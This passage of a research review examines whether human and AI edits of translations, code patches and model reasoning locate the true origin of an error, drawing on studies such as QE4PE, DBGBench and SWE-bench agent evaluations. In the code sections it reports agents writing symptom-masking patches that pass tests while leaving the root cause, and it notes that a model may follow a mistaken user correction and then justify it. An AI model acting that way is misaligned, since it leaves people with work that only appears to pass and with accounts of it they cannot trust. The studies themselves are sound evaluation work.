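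Kanojia and colleagues looked for segments where a poor translation got little editing or a good one has many BAD words. They tested nine systems that predict quality scores, and all nine were worse at ranking these segments than at ranking others from the same language pair with similar human scores.

### Errors that editors leave in

Edits can also cover too little, which matters more for finding where an error began. Kreutzer and colleagues describe a "telephone game" effect, in which a mistake in meaning survives because the sentence reads well and something more obvious needs fixing elsewhere. In one example, the machine turned the name of a program, cadnano, into "Caboano", and the corrected version still has "Caboano". In another, a speaker looks at "the chemistry of the ocean today", meaning the oceans as they now are, but the machine took "today" to describe when the speaker looks.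 The editor changed the verb, made the ocean plural and changed "today" to "daily", so the diff marks the misread word even though the misreading remains.

These are a few hand-picked examples, and the paper doesn't count them. *Beyond Human-Only* (Liu, Riley and colleagues, 2024) measures a related tendency. Professional editors changed 68.2% of segments in GPT-4's English–German translations but only 35.4% in human translations, even though the human translations had more serious or more numerous errors on average. The researchers suggest that editors overlook errors in human text because its patterns are familiar, while machine text looks odd and draws attention. If so, edits depend more on how strange the text looks than on whether it is wrong. Models now write more fluently than in 2024, and we expect that to hide more of their errors.

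### Does highlighting change what editors touch?

If attention decides where people edit, highlighting suspected errors should change where they edit. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *QE4PE* with 42 professional post-editors working from English into Italian or Dutch. Three per language edited the texts first, to provide highlights based on what at least two of them changed. In the main experiment, 24 others edited the same documents, with three per language in each of four conditions. The rest judged quality.

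| Highlights shown | Italian: text edited | Italian: edits inside highlights | Dutch: text edited | Dutch: edits inside highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | – | 14% | – |
| Where earlier editors made changes | 12% | 45% | 10% | 53% |
| Where the translation model was uncertain | 13% | 21% | 11% | 36% |
| Where a trained error detector found errors | 16% | 22% | 9% | 33% |

With highlights of any kind, the Italian group edited more than twice as much as without them, while the Dutch group edited about a third less. In all but one condition, most of the edited text was outside the highlights.

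Editors might change highlighted text because it is highlighted, or because it was wrong anyway. To separate the two, Sarti and colleagues also checked where the same highlights would have fallen in text edited by people who hadn't seen them. For Dutch, with the highlights from earlier editors, text inside a highlight was 4.3 times as likely to be edited as text outside when editors could see the highlights, and 2.6 times when they couldn't, so the highlights did draw edits to the marked text. For Italian, the ratios were 4.6 with visible highlights and 6.0 without. Seeing the highlights made Italian editors change more, but the extra changes weren't concentrated inside the highlights.

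The researchers suggest cultural differences, and report that the pattern held for all participants in each language. But each baseline group had only three people, so the Italian baseline may have happened to contain light editors.

In a small part of the study, the researchers planted 13 serious errors in the texts, such as a negated statement or a wrong number. Editors with highlights corrected 16 to 20% more of these errors than editors without. Yet most of the editors with highlights said afterwards that the highlights had not influenced their choices or helped them find errors they would have missed. Asking people why they edited a passage may therefore not reveal what drew them to it.

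### How far this carries over to reasoning

Some of this should hold for anyone correcting a model's working. Their diffs will mix corrections of real errors with edits that follow from those corrections and edits made for taste. They will also miss errors that read well, as "15 × 24 = 340" and "Caboano" both do.

When a correction to one word requires changes to others for grammatical agreement, a missed change is obvious within the sentence. Any German reader will stumble over "um ein dichten Wald". In multi-step reasoning, a correction to one step can require changes to the steps inferred from it, and an incomplete correction can look fine. After edit C, a reader has to remember the 360 from step 1 to see the problem in step 2, and in a long answer the two numbers may be pages apart.

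Translators can also check each sentence against the source, which the QE4PE editing screen showed beside the translation. A wrong word in the first sentence seldom prevents them from judging the fifth, except on matters such as terminology and pronouns. Someone checking "306 ÷ 18 = 17" can see the question, but 306 isn't in it, so they must redo steps 1 to 3 to check that number. Translators missed errors even with the source in view, so we expect people correcting reasoning to miss more. But a calculation also gives an editor less to polish than a novel does. The size of both effects is unknown, and the percentages from translation can't be used to estimate it.

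There seems to be no published count of how often people who correct a model's reasoning leave the root error unchanged. Developers' patches are a closer parallel than translation because a fault in one part of a program can cause a failure in another, but both involve editing a different kind of text from a model's reasoning.

The closest thing to direct evidence is a remark in *Deep Interaction* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces an interface for editing a model's reasoning. The paper reports that flawed reasoning usually has a correct opening, a middle with clear errors, and a later part that may follow a plausible strategy but inherits the earlier mistakes. According to the paper, users in practice mainly edit the middle, then delete the rest, revise some of it or leave it alone to save effort.

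This would be encouraging if taken at face value, since origin-only edits would be common and downstream edits rare, but the paper gives no numbers for it. The interface also makes this behaviour more likely. After an edit, the software discards most of the later text and has the model write a new answer, so users gain little by correcting the consequences themselves. An ordinary text box doesn't do this. The "clear errors" may also begin after the origin, in which case users are editing the exposure point. Most of the paper's large-scale tests replace people with a program that simulates their corrections using the reference solution. Its user study measured time and satisfaction, not where people edited.

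*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) asked people to diagnose errors in long reasoning but not to correct them. Some looked first at the model's plan, others at key assumptions or results, and others at places where the model repeated itself. Several could not trace premises to conclusions when the model had corrected itself or branched off. People who start in different places may well edit different steps, even if they agree the answer is wrong.

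Researchers could obtain the missing count without much difficulty by planting one false step in a solution, asking people to correct the whole text in an ordinary editor, and counting how many change that step. Sarti and colleagues planted errors in their translations in a similar way. The count would be a first estimate, because a planted mistake may be easier or harder to notice than one the model made itself.

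## Code: where the fault lies and where the fix goes

In a program, as in a worked solution, one part uses the results of another, so a mistake in one function can make a distant one crash. Programmers call the mistaken code (the origin) the *fault* and the misbehaviour a user sees (a downstream symptom) the *failure*. A *patch* is a diff meant to stop the failure. Code is easier to study than translations or written reasoning in that anyone can run the patched program on new inputs to see whether the patch works.

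### What twelve programmers changed

For *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?* (Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues, 2017), 11 professional software engineers and one researcher worked on 27 real bugs in the widely used search programs find and grep. For each bug, they received a short report, the source code and a test that failed because of the bug. They identified the code needed to explain the failure, described how it came about, and wrote a patch. The collection, DBGBench, records where they thought the error was separately from where they edited the code, whereas a diff records only the edits.

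Participants largely agreed about the fault. For most bugs, more than 75% of them independently named the same location. Fewer agreed on a second location, between a half and two thirds for the middle half of the bugs. On average, 10 of the 12 participants gave essentially the same explanation. The specialists who marked errors in runs of agent teams disagreed far more, but their task was harder. The programmers in this study could run the faulty program as often as they liked, and each could name several locations, so two of them could agree on one and differ on the rest.

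A typical explanation of a fault refers to ten statements in three or four separate stretches of code, often in different functions or files, so even people who agree about the fault may be unable to point to a single line. Saarland University's web page *About DBGBENCH* counts a location as important if at least half the participants reported it independently.

How participants searched depended on the failure. When the program crashed, they worked backwards from the crash in 55 of 137 answers. When it ran but gave the wrong output, they followed the execution forwards in 112 of 270 answers. Böhme and colleagues point out that the fault behind a wrong output can be very far from the line that prints it. A wrong total at the end of a worked solution is this second kind of failure.

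The participants wrote 290 patches. Of these, 282 (97%) passed the test that had failed, but only 182 (63%) passed a code review by two of the researchers, who rejected a patch only if they could give a reason.

| Reason for rejection | Patches | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 60 | the patch breaks something that used to work |
| Incomplete fix | 22 | the same bug still causes a failure on another input |
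| Treating the symptom | 19 | the root cause remains, for example because the patch only deletes the check that failed |
| Incorrect workaround | 7 | the patch changes something it shouldn't, such as a third-party library |

About 100 patches therefore passed the test but were still wrong. Anyone who checked only that the original complaint had gone away would have accepted them all. But only 19 of the 290 patches (7%) treated the symptom, and regressions were three times as common.

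Ordinary editing would probably produce a higher share of symptom fixes. In the questionnaire, participants had to explain the root cause before giving a patch, and they spent an average of 32 minutes on the diagnosis and 16 on the patch. Few people spend that long diagnosing a chatbot's answer before they correct it.

### A bug with several correct fixes

One of the bugs affects find's `-mtime` option. `find -mtime -2` should list files less than two days old, `-mtime +2` should list older ones, and `-mtime 2` should list those exactly two days old. In the faulty version, all three commands behaved like `-mtime 2`.

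The program uses a function called `get_comp_type` to read the sign. The function looks at the character that a pointer indicates, then moves the pointer on by one. The program calls it twice on the same text:

1. In the first call, the pointer is at the minus sign. The function correctly records "less than" and moves the pointer to the 2.
2. A different part of the program makes the second call. The function finds a 2 where the sign should be, and records "exactly".
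3. The program lists the files that are exactly two days old.

The bug arises because the first call leaves the pointer in its new position for whatever code runs next, though no line is false in the way that "15 × 24 = 340" is. The code that makes the second call probably relies on the pointer moving, since the number it needs comes after the sign.

The example patches that Böhme and colleagues list as correct leave `get_comp_type` unchanged and edit the code around the calls to it. One saves the pointer and restores it after the first call. Another gives the first call a copy so that the original doesn't move, and a third passes a copy to the code that makes the second call. The program's own developers chose to save and restore the pointer. Their fix only adds two lines, so the diff doesn't mark any line of the faulty program. An incorrect patch restored the pointer only when the sign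 was a minus, which fixes `-mtime -2` but leaves `-mtime +2` broken.

This bug is not unusual. For 18 of the 27 bugs, at least one participant found a correct fix that differed in concept from the developers' own. For example, if a program crashes because it uses uninitialized memory, one person may initialize the memory and another may add a check before the program uses it.

Of the 290 patches, 200 changed at least one statement in the joint diagnosis, and the other 90 changed none. Böhme and colleagues also write that fault locations and fix locations do not overlap, but their own count contradicts this. The paper doesn't report how many of the 90 were correct, but the developers' fix for `find` would be among them.

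### Does another input still fail?

A fix away from the faulty statement can therefore address the root cause. Checking whether other inputs that trigger the same fault still fail is more useful than checking where the fix was made. This test comes from the reviewers' definition that a correct patch introduces no new errors and leaves no other test failing because of the same bug. The incorrect patch for `find` still fails when given a plus sign.

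The bolts problem shows why location is a poor substitute for this test. Suppose the shop keeps the calculation in a spreadsheet, with one cell for each step, and someone has typed 340 into the first cell instead of a formula that multiplies the number of crates by 24. Here are three possible repairs, checked on the original order of 15 crates and on a later order of 30, which should bring in £180.

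| Repair | 15 crates | 30 crates |
|---|---|---|
| Type £90 into the last cell | £90 | £90 |
| Type 360 into the first cell | £90 | £90 |
| Make the later cells multiply the crates by 24 themselves | £90 | £180 |

Typing 360 changes the cell where the error began but corrects only one order. The last repair corrects every order, even though it leaves 340 in the faulty first cell.

Unlike a spreadsheet, a written solution answers only one question, so there is no other input to try. Its lines are also claims that someone may believe. Edit B left 340 in step 1 and corrected everything after it. That would be acceptable in a program if nothing else used the 340, but in a written solution it leaves a false statement. Asking the model the same question about 30 crates would test the model, but it wouldn't show whether the edited text is sound.

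Even for code, the test can't detect regressions, which account for the largest group of rejected patches in DBGBench, so a reviewer also has to rerun the tests that passed before. The test also requires someone to think of the other input, or a program to search for it.

### Agents also fix the same bug in different places

Language-model agents now do much of this work, searching the code, editing it and running tests. In *From Finding to Fixing*, Shi, Yang and Chen (2026) analysed 16,248 trajectories, which are records of single repair attempts. Three models worked on 500 Python problems from SWE-bench Verified and 854 Java bugs from Defects4J. Both are standard collections that include the developers' patches.

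| | SWE-bench Verified | Defects4J |
|---|---|---|
| Successful patches change different lines | 39.3% | 44.7% |
| Successful patches change different files | 11.6% | 9.9% |
| Developers' patch only inserts lines | 20.0% | 28.8% |
| Developers' patch inserts lines in at least one place without changing any there | 52.4% | 63.6% |

The first two rows compare patches that the same model wrote for the same bug in different attempts, counting only patches that passed the benchmark's tests. A reviewer might still reject some of these patches, and they may account for some of the variation. The last two rows cover patches that developers wrote. Where these patches insert code, there is no original line to mark, as with a missing step in a worked solution.

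Despite this, researchers commonly treat the lines or functions in the developers' patch as the correct answer when they evaluate *fault localization*, which means finding the code responsible for a failure. Shi and colleagues gave the agents the output of six recent localization methods. The share of bugs repaired fell in 17 of 18 comparisons, but never by more than 4.5 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The agents had little need for this help, since in 89 to 99% of attempts without it they already opened a file that the developers had changed.

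The methods' output was sometimes wrong, so Shi and colleagues also tested one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with accurate information. They gave it the functions or classes that the developers had changed, a description of the bug's cause, or both. The table shows the share of bugs the model repaired.

| Bugs | No help | Location | Cause | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (500) | 73.4% | 76.2% | 77.8% | 80.0% |
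| The same bugs, with clues to the location removed from the reports | 68.4% | 73.0% | 75.4% | 81.4% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (480, with images in the reports) | 33.3% | 35.2% | 40.0% | 42.1% |
| SWE-bench Pro (221, with larger fixes) | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.9% | 52.9% |

In the first three rows, the cause helped more than the location, and both together helped most. On SWE-bench Pro, the location helped slightly more than the cause, and adding the cause to it gained nothing. This is weak evidence that locations are better, because the difference is two bugs out of 221 and the model attempted each bug only once per condition. Still, the advantage of causes may not extend to fixes spread over many files. The average patch in SWE-bench Pro changes nearly four files, compared with 1.25 in SWE-bench Verified.

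The measured gains from describing the cause may also be too high, because the agent that wrote the descriptions could see the developers' patch. It was instructed to leave out the location and the fix, but a good description of a fault often implies how to fix it.

### How models miss the cause

Chart-24, a bug from Defects4J, illustrates what a model can miss when it knows only where a program failed. The buggy function turns a number into a colour. It limits the number to an allowed range and stores the result as v, but calculates the colour value g from the original number instead of v. For an input of −0.5, v is 0 and g is −127, and the program crashes because a colour value can't be negative.

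*DebugRepair* (Wu, Pei et al., 2026) uses the example to explain why error messages are not enough. The message shows that g is out of range, so a model given the code and the message adds a line that forces g into the valid range. If the model is also given the runtime values (−0.5, then 0, then −127), they show that the limit on v worked and that g was computed without it. DebugRepair therefore has the model insert print statements, runs the program, and gives the printed values back to the model. With DeepSeek-V3, it correctly fixed 295 bugs in Defects4J, 59 more than the next-best method.

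Wu and colleagues call the patch that limits g incorrect because it masks the symptom. But if the patch limits g to between 0 and 255, it gives the same colour as the real fix for every input. With either change, a number below the range becomes 0, a number above it becomes 255, and a number inside it stays the same. The working test therefore wouldn't flag this patch, since no other input would fail. The case against the patch is that it makes the code harder to follow, because the next programmer will find a limited v that the colour doesn't use.

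Reviewers have found many more such patches by reading the code. In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) tested two agents, both using GPT-5.2, on 178 memory errors and similar security bugs. One was OpenAI's general coding agent, Codex, and the other was their own system, Kumushi, which runs variants of the crashing input, ranks the functions most likely to be involved, and shows the model the top 20.

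They also automated the working test. For each bug, a program altered the crashing input for 12 hours, looking for other inputs that still crashed the patched code. It found such inputs for 21 of the 174 Codex patches that had passed the ordinary tests, and for 23 of the 175 from Kumushi.

Three people with security research experience then examined each of the 305 surviving patches. By majority vote, they labelled 57 (19%) as symptom fixes, 34 from Codex and 23 from Kumushi. The most common kind, with 20 cases, was a guard at the point of the crash. In some of these cases, the 12-hour search may have missed an input that still triggers a failure. In others, the guard may block every such failure, as in Chart-24, and the objection is to how the code is written. The labels are also uncertain because the raters agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.57 for Codex's patches and 0.62 for Kumushi's).

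The share is higher than the 7% among the patches in DBGBench, but the two figures aren't comparable because the bugs differ and each set of reviewers understood "symptom fix" differently.

In one case, the two agents changed the same line and received different labels. The bug is in libxml2, a library for reading XML files. After a failed attempt to enlarge its memory buffer, one function points the reading position at an empty string. A second function moves the position back by one character, to before the start of the string, and a third reads from there and crashes. Kumushi's patch prevents the second function from moving back past the start. Codex's patch makes that function stop if the parser has already marked itself as finished, so the crash can still happen if the function runs before then.

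The raters called Kumushi's patch a root-cause fix and Codex's a symptom fix, a distinction they couldn't have drawn from the edit location alone. Kumushi's patch also keeps a value within its valid range, much like the Chart-24 patch that Wu and colleagues reject. Whether such a limit counts as a root-cause fix depends on which rule the reviewer thinks the program broke.

To find out why repairs fail, Wang and colleagues earlier examined 24 bugs that another agent, PatchAgent, could not repair in any of ten attempts. PatchAgent reads the code, but its only information about the program's run is the crash report.

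- In 9 cases it never found or examined the right place.
- In 9 it examined the right line but then edited somewhere else.
- In the remaining 6 it stayed on the right line, but its patches failed to compile or didn't stop the crash.

"Right" here means the place the developers changed. This standard is questionable because a correct fix can go elsewhere and, as Wang and colleagues note, developers often fix symptoms too. The sample also contains only failures, so it can't show how often an agent that makes a mistake along the way still produces a patch that passes.

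An agent can find the cause of a bug and then lose track of it, as Codex did with a bug in the audio library libsndfile. The library accepts files whose stated block size doesn't fit the decoding loop, which then writes past the end of its memory. Codex wrote down a check that would reject such files at the start, but dropped the idea after reading several related functions. Its final patch instead guards each write inside the loop. Kumushi put the check in the file-opening function, which was at the top of its list.

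Raters comparing the two agents' patches for the same bug preferred Kumushi's in 68 cases and Codex's in 39, with 37 ties. The ranked list may not be the only reason, because Kumushi's instructions also included advice on writing good fixes, which Codex didn't receive, and Kumushi used nearly five times as many tokens. Kumushi also made changes unrelated to the bug in 28% of its patches, compared with 22% of Codex's. This kind of over-editing now has its own benchmark.

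Models that can't explore or run the code seem to miss the cause more often. In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 to repair bugs in Defects4J, taking a single response each time. They judged 72.7% of 812 sampled repairs faulty. In 45.9% of the faulty repairs, or a third of the whole sample, the model had changed code that didn't cause the bug. They used the developers' fix as their reference, so they may have counted some valid repairs made elsewhere as misses. But many of the faulty repairs also failed the tests, and the verdict on those doesn't depend on where the developers made their change.

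### Giving the agent a chain of causes

If agents mostly find the right file but misunderstand the bug, an account of how the failure comes about should help them more than a list of suspicious lines. Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*, built a tool called FORECAST that produces such an account without a language model. It works in four steps:

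1. It runs the failing tests, along with passing tests that use some of the same code. It records which branches the program takes, how values compare, where the program sets and uses each variable, and which functions call which.
2. At each function that both kinds of run reach, it selects the observation that best separates failing runs from passing ones. It also notes any function that only failing runs call.
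3. It discards weak observations and keeps at most ten, in the order in which they occur in the run.
4. It adds this list, the *cause chain*, to the bug report that the agent receives.

The score in step 2 is the Matthews correlation. Let a be the number of failing runs in which the observation holds and b the number in which it doesn't, and let c and d be the same counts for passing runs. (The tool can in fact count a run twice if it calls a function repeatedly.) The score is then

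(ad − bc) / √((a + c)(a + b)(c + d)(b + d)),

which is 1 if the observation holds in every failing run and in no passing one.

Smytzek and colleagues demonstrate the tool on a small calculator program whose subtraction function adds by mistake. Seven tests pass and two fail. In one failing run, 2 × (1 − 1), the multiplication function calls the subtraction function, which happens in no passing run. So a = 1, b = 1, c = 0 and d = 7, and the score is 7/√112, or 0.66. This observation enters the chain and leads to the function that contains the fault.

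The chain does not include the faulty line. One of the passing tests, 1 − 0, also runs that line and gives the right answer because adding zero and subtracting zero have the same result. The only observation with a perfect score is that the multiplication reads its left-hand number directly, which is unrelated to subtraction. It separates passing runs from failing ones only because of which expressions the tests contain.

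Even so, the chains helped a great deal. On the 300 problems of SWE-bench Lite, five repair agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 resolved 48.5% without the chains and 70.9% with them. With the open model Qwen3.5, the share rose from 31.2% to 56.1%. All five agents improved with both models.

Smytzek and colleagues gave two of the agents altered versions of the chain to learn which part of it mattered. The table shows how many of the 300 problems each agent resolved with Qwen3.5.

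| Added to the bug report | mini-SWE-agent | RepairAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 118 | 52 |
| The cause chain | 198 | 173 |
| A chain from another problem in the same project | 119 | 54 |
| Only the locations in the chain | 125 | 66 |
| The same causes in random order | 150 | 96 |
| The failing tests and their output | 150 | – |
| The cause chain, the failing tests and their output | 234 | – |

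The locations alone kept about a tenth of the gain. This fits Shi and colleagues' finding that even accurate locations add little, although the locations here came from the chain, not the fix. In 45% of the problems, the chain named no file the developers had changed, yet the gains were only three or four percentage points smaller than in the other problems. An agent can evidently use a description of how a run went wrong even if it doesn't include the place to edit.

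Part of the improvement comes from access to the tests. FORECAST needs a test that reproduces the failure, and in these experiments it used the developers' tests, which a repair must also pass to count as successful. Three of the five agents, including mini-SWE-agent, have no other access to those tests. When mini-SWE-agent received the failing tests and their output instead of the chain, it achieved 40% of the gain. But RepairAgent runs the developers' tests with or without the chain, and it gained more than any other agent. Many real bug reports come without such a test, and Smytzek and colleagues did not try FORECAST with model-written tests.

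They also didn't measure whether the chains led to fewer symptom fixes. One of them compared 50 successful patches from each of two agents with the developers' patches, and judged that 43 from one agent and 45 from the other behaved the same way as the developers'. The rest passed the tests but missed part of what the developers intended.

Calling the items in a chain "causes" also overstates what FORECAST checks. Each item distinguishes failing runs from passing ones, but FORECAST never changes the program's state to see whether the failure would disappear. The items therefore meet a weaker standard than a decisive error, which must turn failure into success when corrected.

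## Collecting edits that reveal the origin

Researchers who study existing translations or patches have to take the edits as they are, but a project that collects new edits can choose what to ask for. That choice affects whether the diff contains the origin and whether anyone can recognize it.

### Four instructions

The table shows what editors would probably do with the bolts solution, which has 340 instead of 360 in step 1, under four instructions. These are predictions based on the example, because there seems to be no published comparison of the four instructions on model reasoning.

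| Instruction | Likely edit | Cost | What the edit hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the final answer | A: only £85 changes | seconds, for someone who knows the total | everything about steps 1 to 4 |
| Make the whole text right | D: all ten wrong numbers change; sometimes E, a new solution | checking and retyping every step | which change was the origin |
| Change as little as possible | A, or C: only the 340 changes | little typing, but some thought about what is necessary | errors that the editor saw and left alone |
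| Correct the first wrong step and let the model rewrite the rest | C, which the model turns into D | reading up to the error, running the model, checking the new text | later mistakes that the editor never reached |

None of these instructions calls for edit B, which corrects steps 2 to 5 but leaves the 340 in step 1. An editor told to correct the whole text could still produce it by working backwards from the answer and stopping one step too early.

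A project that needs only the right total can collect it in a separate box. This provides the same information as edit A without anyone having to write the false equation "17 × £5 = £90".

The smallest edit that satisfies "Change as little as possible" depends on what the changes have to achieve, which the instruction leaves open. It is edit A if only the answer must be right, edit C if every equation must be true by itself, and edit D, with its ten changes, if the text must also be consistent. A careful editor would produce edit D if told to "Make every statement true, and leave alone what is already right." This instruction would also discourage rewriting and changes based on taste.

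Letting the model rewrite the steps after an edit can produce a complete correction from a single changed number, but it can also hide an earlier error that the editor missed. Suppose the model had written 350 in step 1, so that step 4 gave 17.5 bags. An editor who thinks the half bag is the first mistake could change step 4 to "324 ÷ 18 = 18", and the model would then write £90. Nobody would have a reason to look at the 350 again because the final answer is right.

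The project also needs to save the editor's change before the model continues. If it keeps only the original and the final text, the diff will be a flat list like the one for edit D.

### What happens when models are told to preserve code

Models that edit code change less of it when told to keep their changes small. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted bugs in 400 short Python functions by making one or two small alterations to each from a fixed list, such as turning < into <= or shifting an index by one. Undoing the alterations gives a known minimal patch, which changes a single token in half of the functions.

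The researchers gave each model the specification and the faulty code, followed by one of two requests. The first was "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." The second added "but keep as much of the original code as possible".

To measure over-editing, let C be the faulty code, G the code after the minimal patch and M the model's version. Let d be the number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one version into another, divided by the length of the longer one. The excess edit distance is then

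d(M, C) − d(G, C),

which is 0 if the model changes exactly as much as the minimal patch does. Zhu and colleagues averaged it over the repairs that passed the tests.

The extra words lowered the excess in all 50 combinations of model and settings, and the average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131. In a function of average length, 110 tokens, that is a drop from about 21 unnecessary token changes to about 14. The share of working repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points, so the smaller changes didn't reduce correctness.

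In a similar experiment, *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) also found a benefit from asking for minimal changes. Without that request, every model tested made less precise edits, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 percentage points. Precision here is roughly the share of changed lines that the repair needed.

Many of the larger edits in the first study resembled edit E. Of the 530 that GPT-5.5 classified, 63% solved the task from scratch and 64% added broad checks or fallbacks (some did both). When a person examined 100 large edits that passed the tests, 79 contained unnecessary changes, 17 were valid alternative fixes and 4 were unclear. So even when a bug is planted, a valid fix can differ from simply undoing it.

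Training can also reduce over-editing. Zhu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a reward that fell as excess editing increased. The model repaired 78.2% of bugs whose types it had not seen in training, with an average excess of 0.050. A version trained to imitate minimal patches repaired 93.2% of bugs whose types it had seen, but only 45.8% of the rest.

These results may not carry over to written reasoning. A one-token patch to a program can repair the whole result because the computer recalculates whatever depends on the corrected line. In a written solution, the later numbers stay the same unless someone edits them too. An editor told to keep as much of the bolts solution as possible may produce edit C.

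### Asking for the cause separately

Edit D produces a sound text but doesn't identify the origin. A project can get both by adding a field where editors record which step went wrong first and what it should have been. For the bolts, the entry would be "step 1, 360". DBGBench likewise recorded programmers' diagnoses separately from their patches.

The field should allow "don't know" for editors who knew the total from the till and changed only the £85. It should also allow for a missing step or a mistake in the question, since in those cases there is no wrong step to name.

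Asking people for the root cause before they edit will make them look for one they might otherwise have ignored, so their edits will no longer show what ordinary users do. Asking afterwards can't influence the edit, but people may just name whatever they changed.

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, asked 125 university students a very similar question. Each student saw ten solutions to grade-school word problems, nine with a planted error and one without. They judged whether each solution was correct and, if not, typed the number of the wrong step. The researchers randomly assigned each student to see the solutions in one of four formats.

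| Format | Correct verdict | Wrong step named | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Highlighted text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Lines of pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph of linked steps | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Students took about a minute per solution, so asking people to identify the root cause of an error is practical for short problems. But when the solutions were shown as plain text, students failed to identify the wrong step about a third of the time, even though the problems were meant for schoolchildren. Showing how the steps connect seems to help a good deal.

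The verdicts are less impressive than they look, because a student who rejected all ten solutions would have scored 90%, more than any group's average. Guessing the right step is harder, since each solution had four to seven. The students also didn't edit anything, so the study can't show how many would have changed the wrong step if asked to correct the text.

### Interfaces that rewrite the rest

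Software for changing one step and rerunning the later ones predates today's reasoning models. *AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2022) splits a task into several prompts and feeds the output of each into the next. In one example, three prompts turn blunt feedback on a presentation into a friendly review. The first lists the problems, the second suggests improvements and the third writes the paragraph. Users can edit the list of problems and rerun the later prompts.

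More recent systems apply the idea to a model's own reasoning:

- Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues (2025), in *Vis-CoT*, draw the steps as a graph. Users can flag a step, prune it along with everything after it that builds on it, or graft on a step of their own. The model continues from the accepted steps and the new one.
- Yoo (2025), in *Co-CoT*, uses only a prompt. The user tells the model in ordinary language to replace, say, step 2, and the prompt instructs the model to recalculate only the steps that depend on it.
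- Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, in *Deep Interaction*, let users edit the reasoning like a document with tracked changes. Before the model writes its new answer, the software finds the edit with a diff, emphasizes it and masks numbers in the unedited text.
- *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a format in which steps refer to one another, so that the software can draw their dependencies. After a correction, the model receives the steps up to that point and the user's feedback.
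- Pang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Reasoning*, present the reasoning as an editable tree in a prototype called Hippo, which stops at some points to ask the user for information.

Four of these systems have been through tests with people. The table shows what the researchers measured.

| System | Participants | Main measurements | What they reported about the edits |
|---|---|---|---|
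| AI Chains | 20 | quality of the result, sense of control, transparency | 77% refined the model's text, 18% undid it, 5% added new text |
| Hippo | 16 | sense of control, understanding, confidence | people rarely edited unless the software asked them to |
| Vis-CoT | 24 | accuracy, time, usability, trust | 2.1 interventions per task |
| Deep Interaction | students, on 200 hard problems | correct solutions within four rounds | no counts by location |

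None of the four papers reports how often people changed the origin. The question hardly applies to AI Chains and Hippo, because their participants worked on open-ended tasks with no known error to find, such as writing a review or deciding whether to confront a friend.

Vis-CoT used problems with right answers, and accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 74.8% to 91.7%. Some of that gain may come from people solving the problems themselves. Only one example in the paper shows where the user made an edit. In it, the model counts the legs of a farmer's cows and chickens, correctly gets 98, and then adds two for the farmer. The user prunes that last step, the origin of the error, and the answer returns to 98.

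Deep Interaction's software uses a diff to locate every edit, so the researchers could have published the distribution of edit locations. Instead, they compared how often students and a program that simulates corrections led the model to a correct solution. Within four rounds, the students succeeded on 172 problems and the program succeeded on 150. These similar success rates don't show that the students and the program changed the same steps.

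Yoo proposes saving each original step together with the user's replacement, which is the record a study of edit locations would need. But the paper contains only one worked conversation and no user study.

In the Hippo study, participants mostly made changes to the tree where the software asked for information. They could also edit the reasoning as plain text, but only four of the 16 added anything of their own there, and one said "I don't know where to start". People will edit the steps that an interface draws their attention to, whether or not the error began there.

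Rewriting also creates work for whoever checks the result. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues warn that a model may follow a user's mistaken correction and then justify it. It is unclear whether the rewritten answers make good training data.

### Testing a protocol with planted errors

A project can test its instructions and interface on errors whose origin it already knows:

1. Take correct solutions, falsify one step in each, and carry the false value through the later steps, as in the bolts solution.
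2. Mix in some solutions without errors, so that editors can't assume there is always something to correct.
3. Assign editors to the instructions at random, and use the same solutions for every group.
4. Save each edit before any model rewrites the text, and compare it with the planted origin.

Three measures summarize the comparison. *Origin recall* is the share of edits that touch the origin. *Origin precision* is the share of changed units that are the origin. The *offset* is the number of steps from the origin to the earliest change. The table shows them for the five edits of the bolts solution, treating each number in the text as one unit.

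| Edit | Origin recall | Origin precision | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: only the final answer | 0 | 0/1 | 4 |
| B: everything except the origin | 0 | 0/9 | 1 |
| C: only the origin | 1 | 1/1 | 0 |
| D: all ten wrong numbers | 1 | 1/10 | 0 |
| E: a new solution | 1 | low; depends on the diff program | 0 |

Edit E gets full recall even if the editor never noticed the 340. Using recall alone therefore rewards editors for discarding the answer, so a project should report precision too. A good edit can still have low precision. D leaves no errors in the text but scores 1/10, because precision measures only how far the diff narrows the search for the origin.

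If the unit is a whole step, an editor who changes "bolts" to "bolts in total" in step 1 has touched the origin without correcting anything. An editor who leaves the text unchanged should count as a miss for recall, but has no precision or offset. The offset becomes negative if an editor also polishes a step before the origin.

In an invented example, a project collects 200 edits of solutions with planted errors, and 130 of them touch the origin. Recall is 65%, with a 95% interval of about 58% to 71% if the edits are independent. If 20 people made ten edits each, and results from the same person correlate at 0.2, the 200 edits give about as much information as 71 independent ones (200 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.2)). The interval then widens to about 53% to 75%, so recruiting more editors may help more than collecting more edits from each.

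Someone should also read the 70 misses. Some may be sound corrections that fix the error in a different way, like the 17 alternative fixes among the large code edits.

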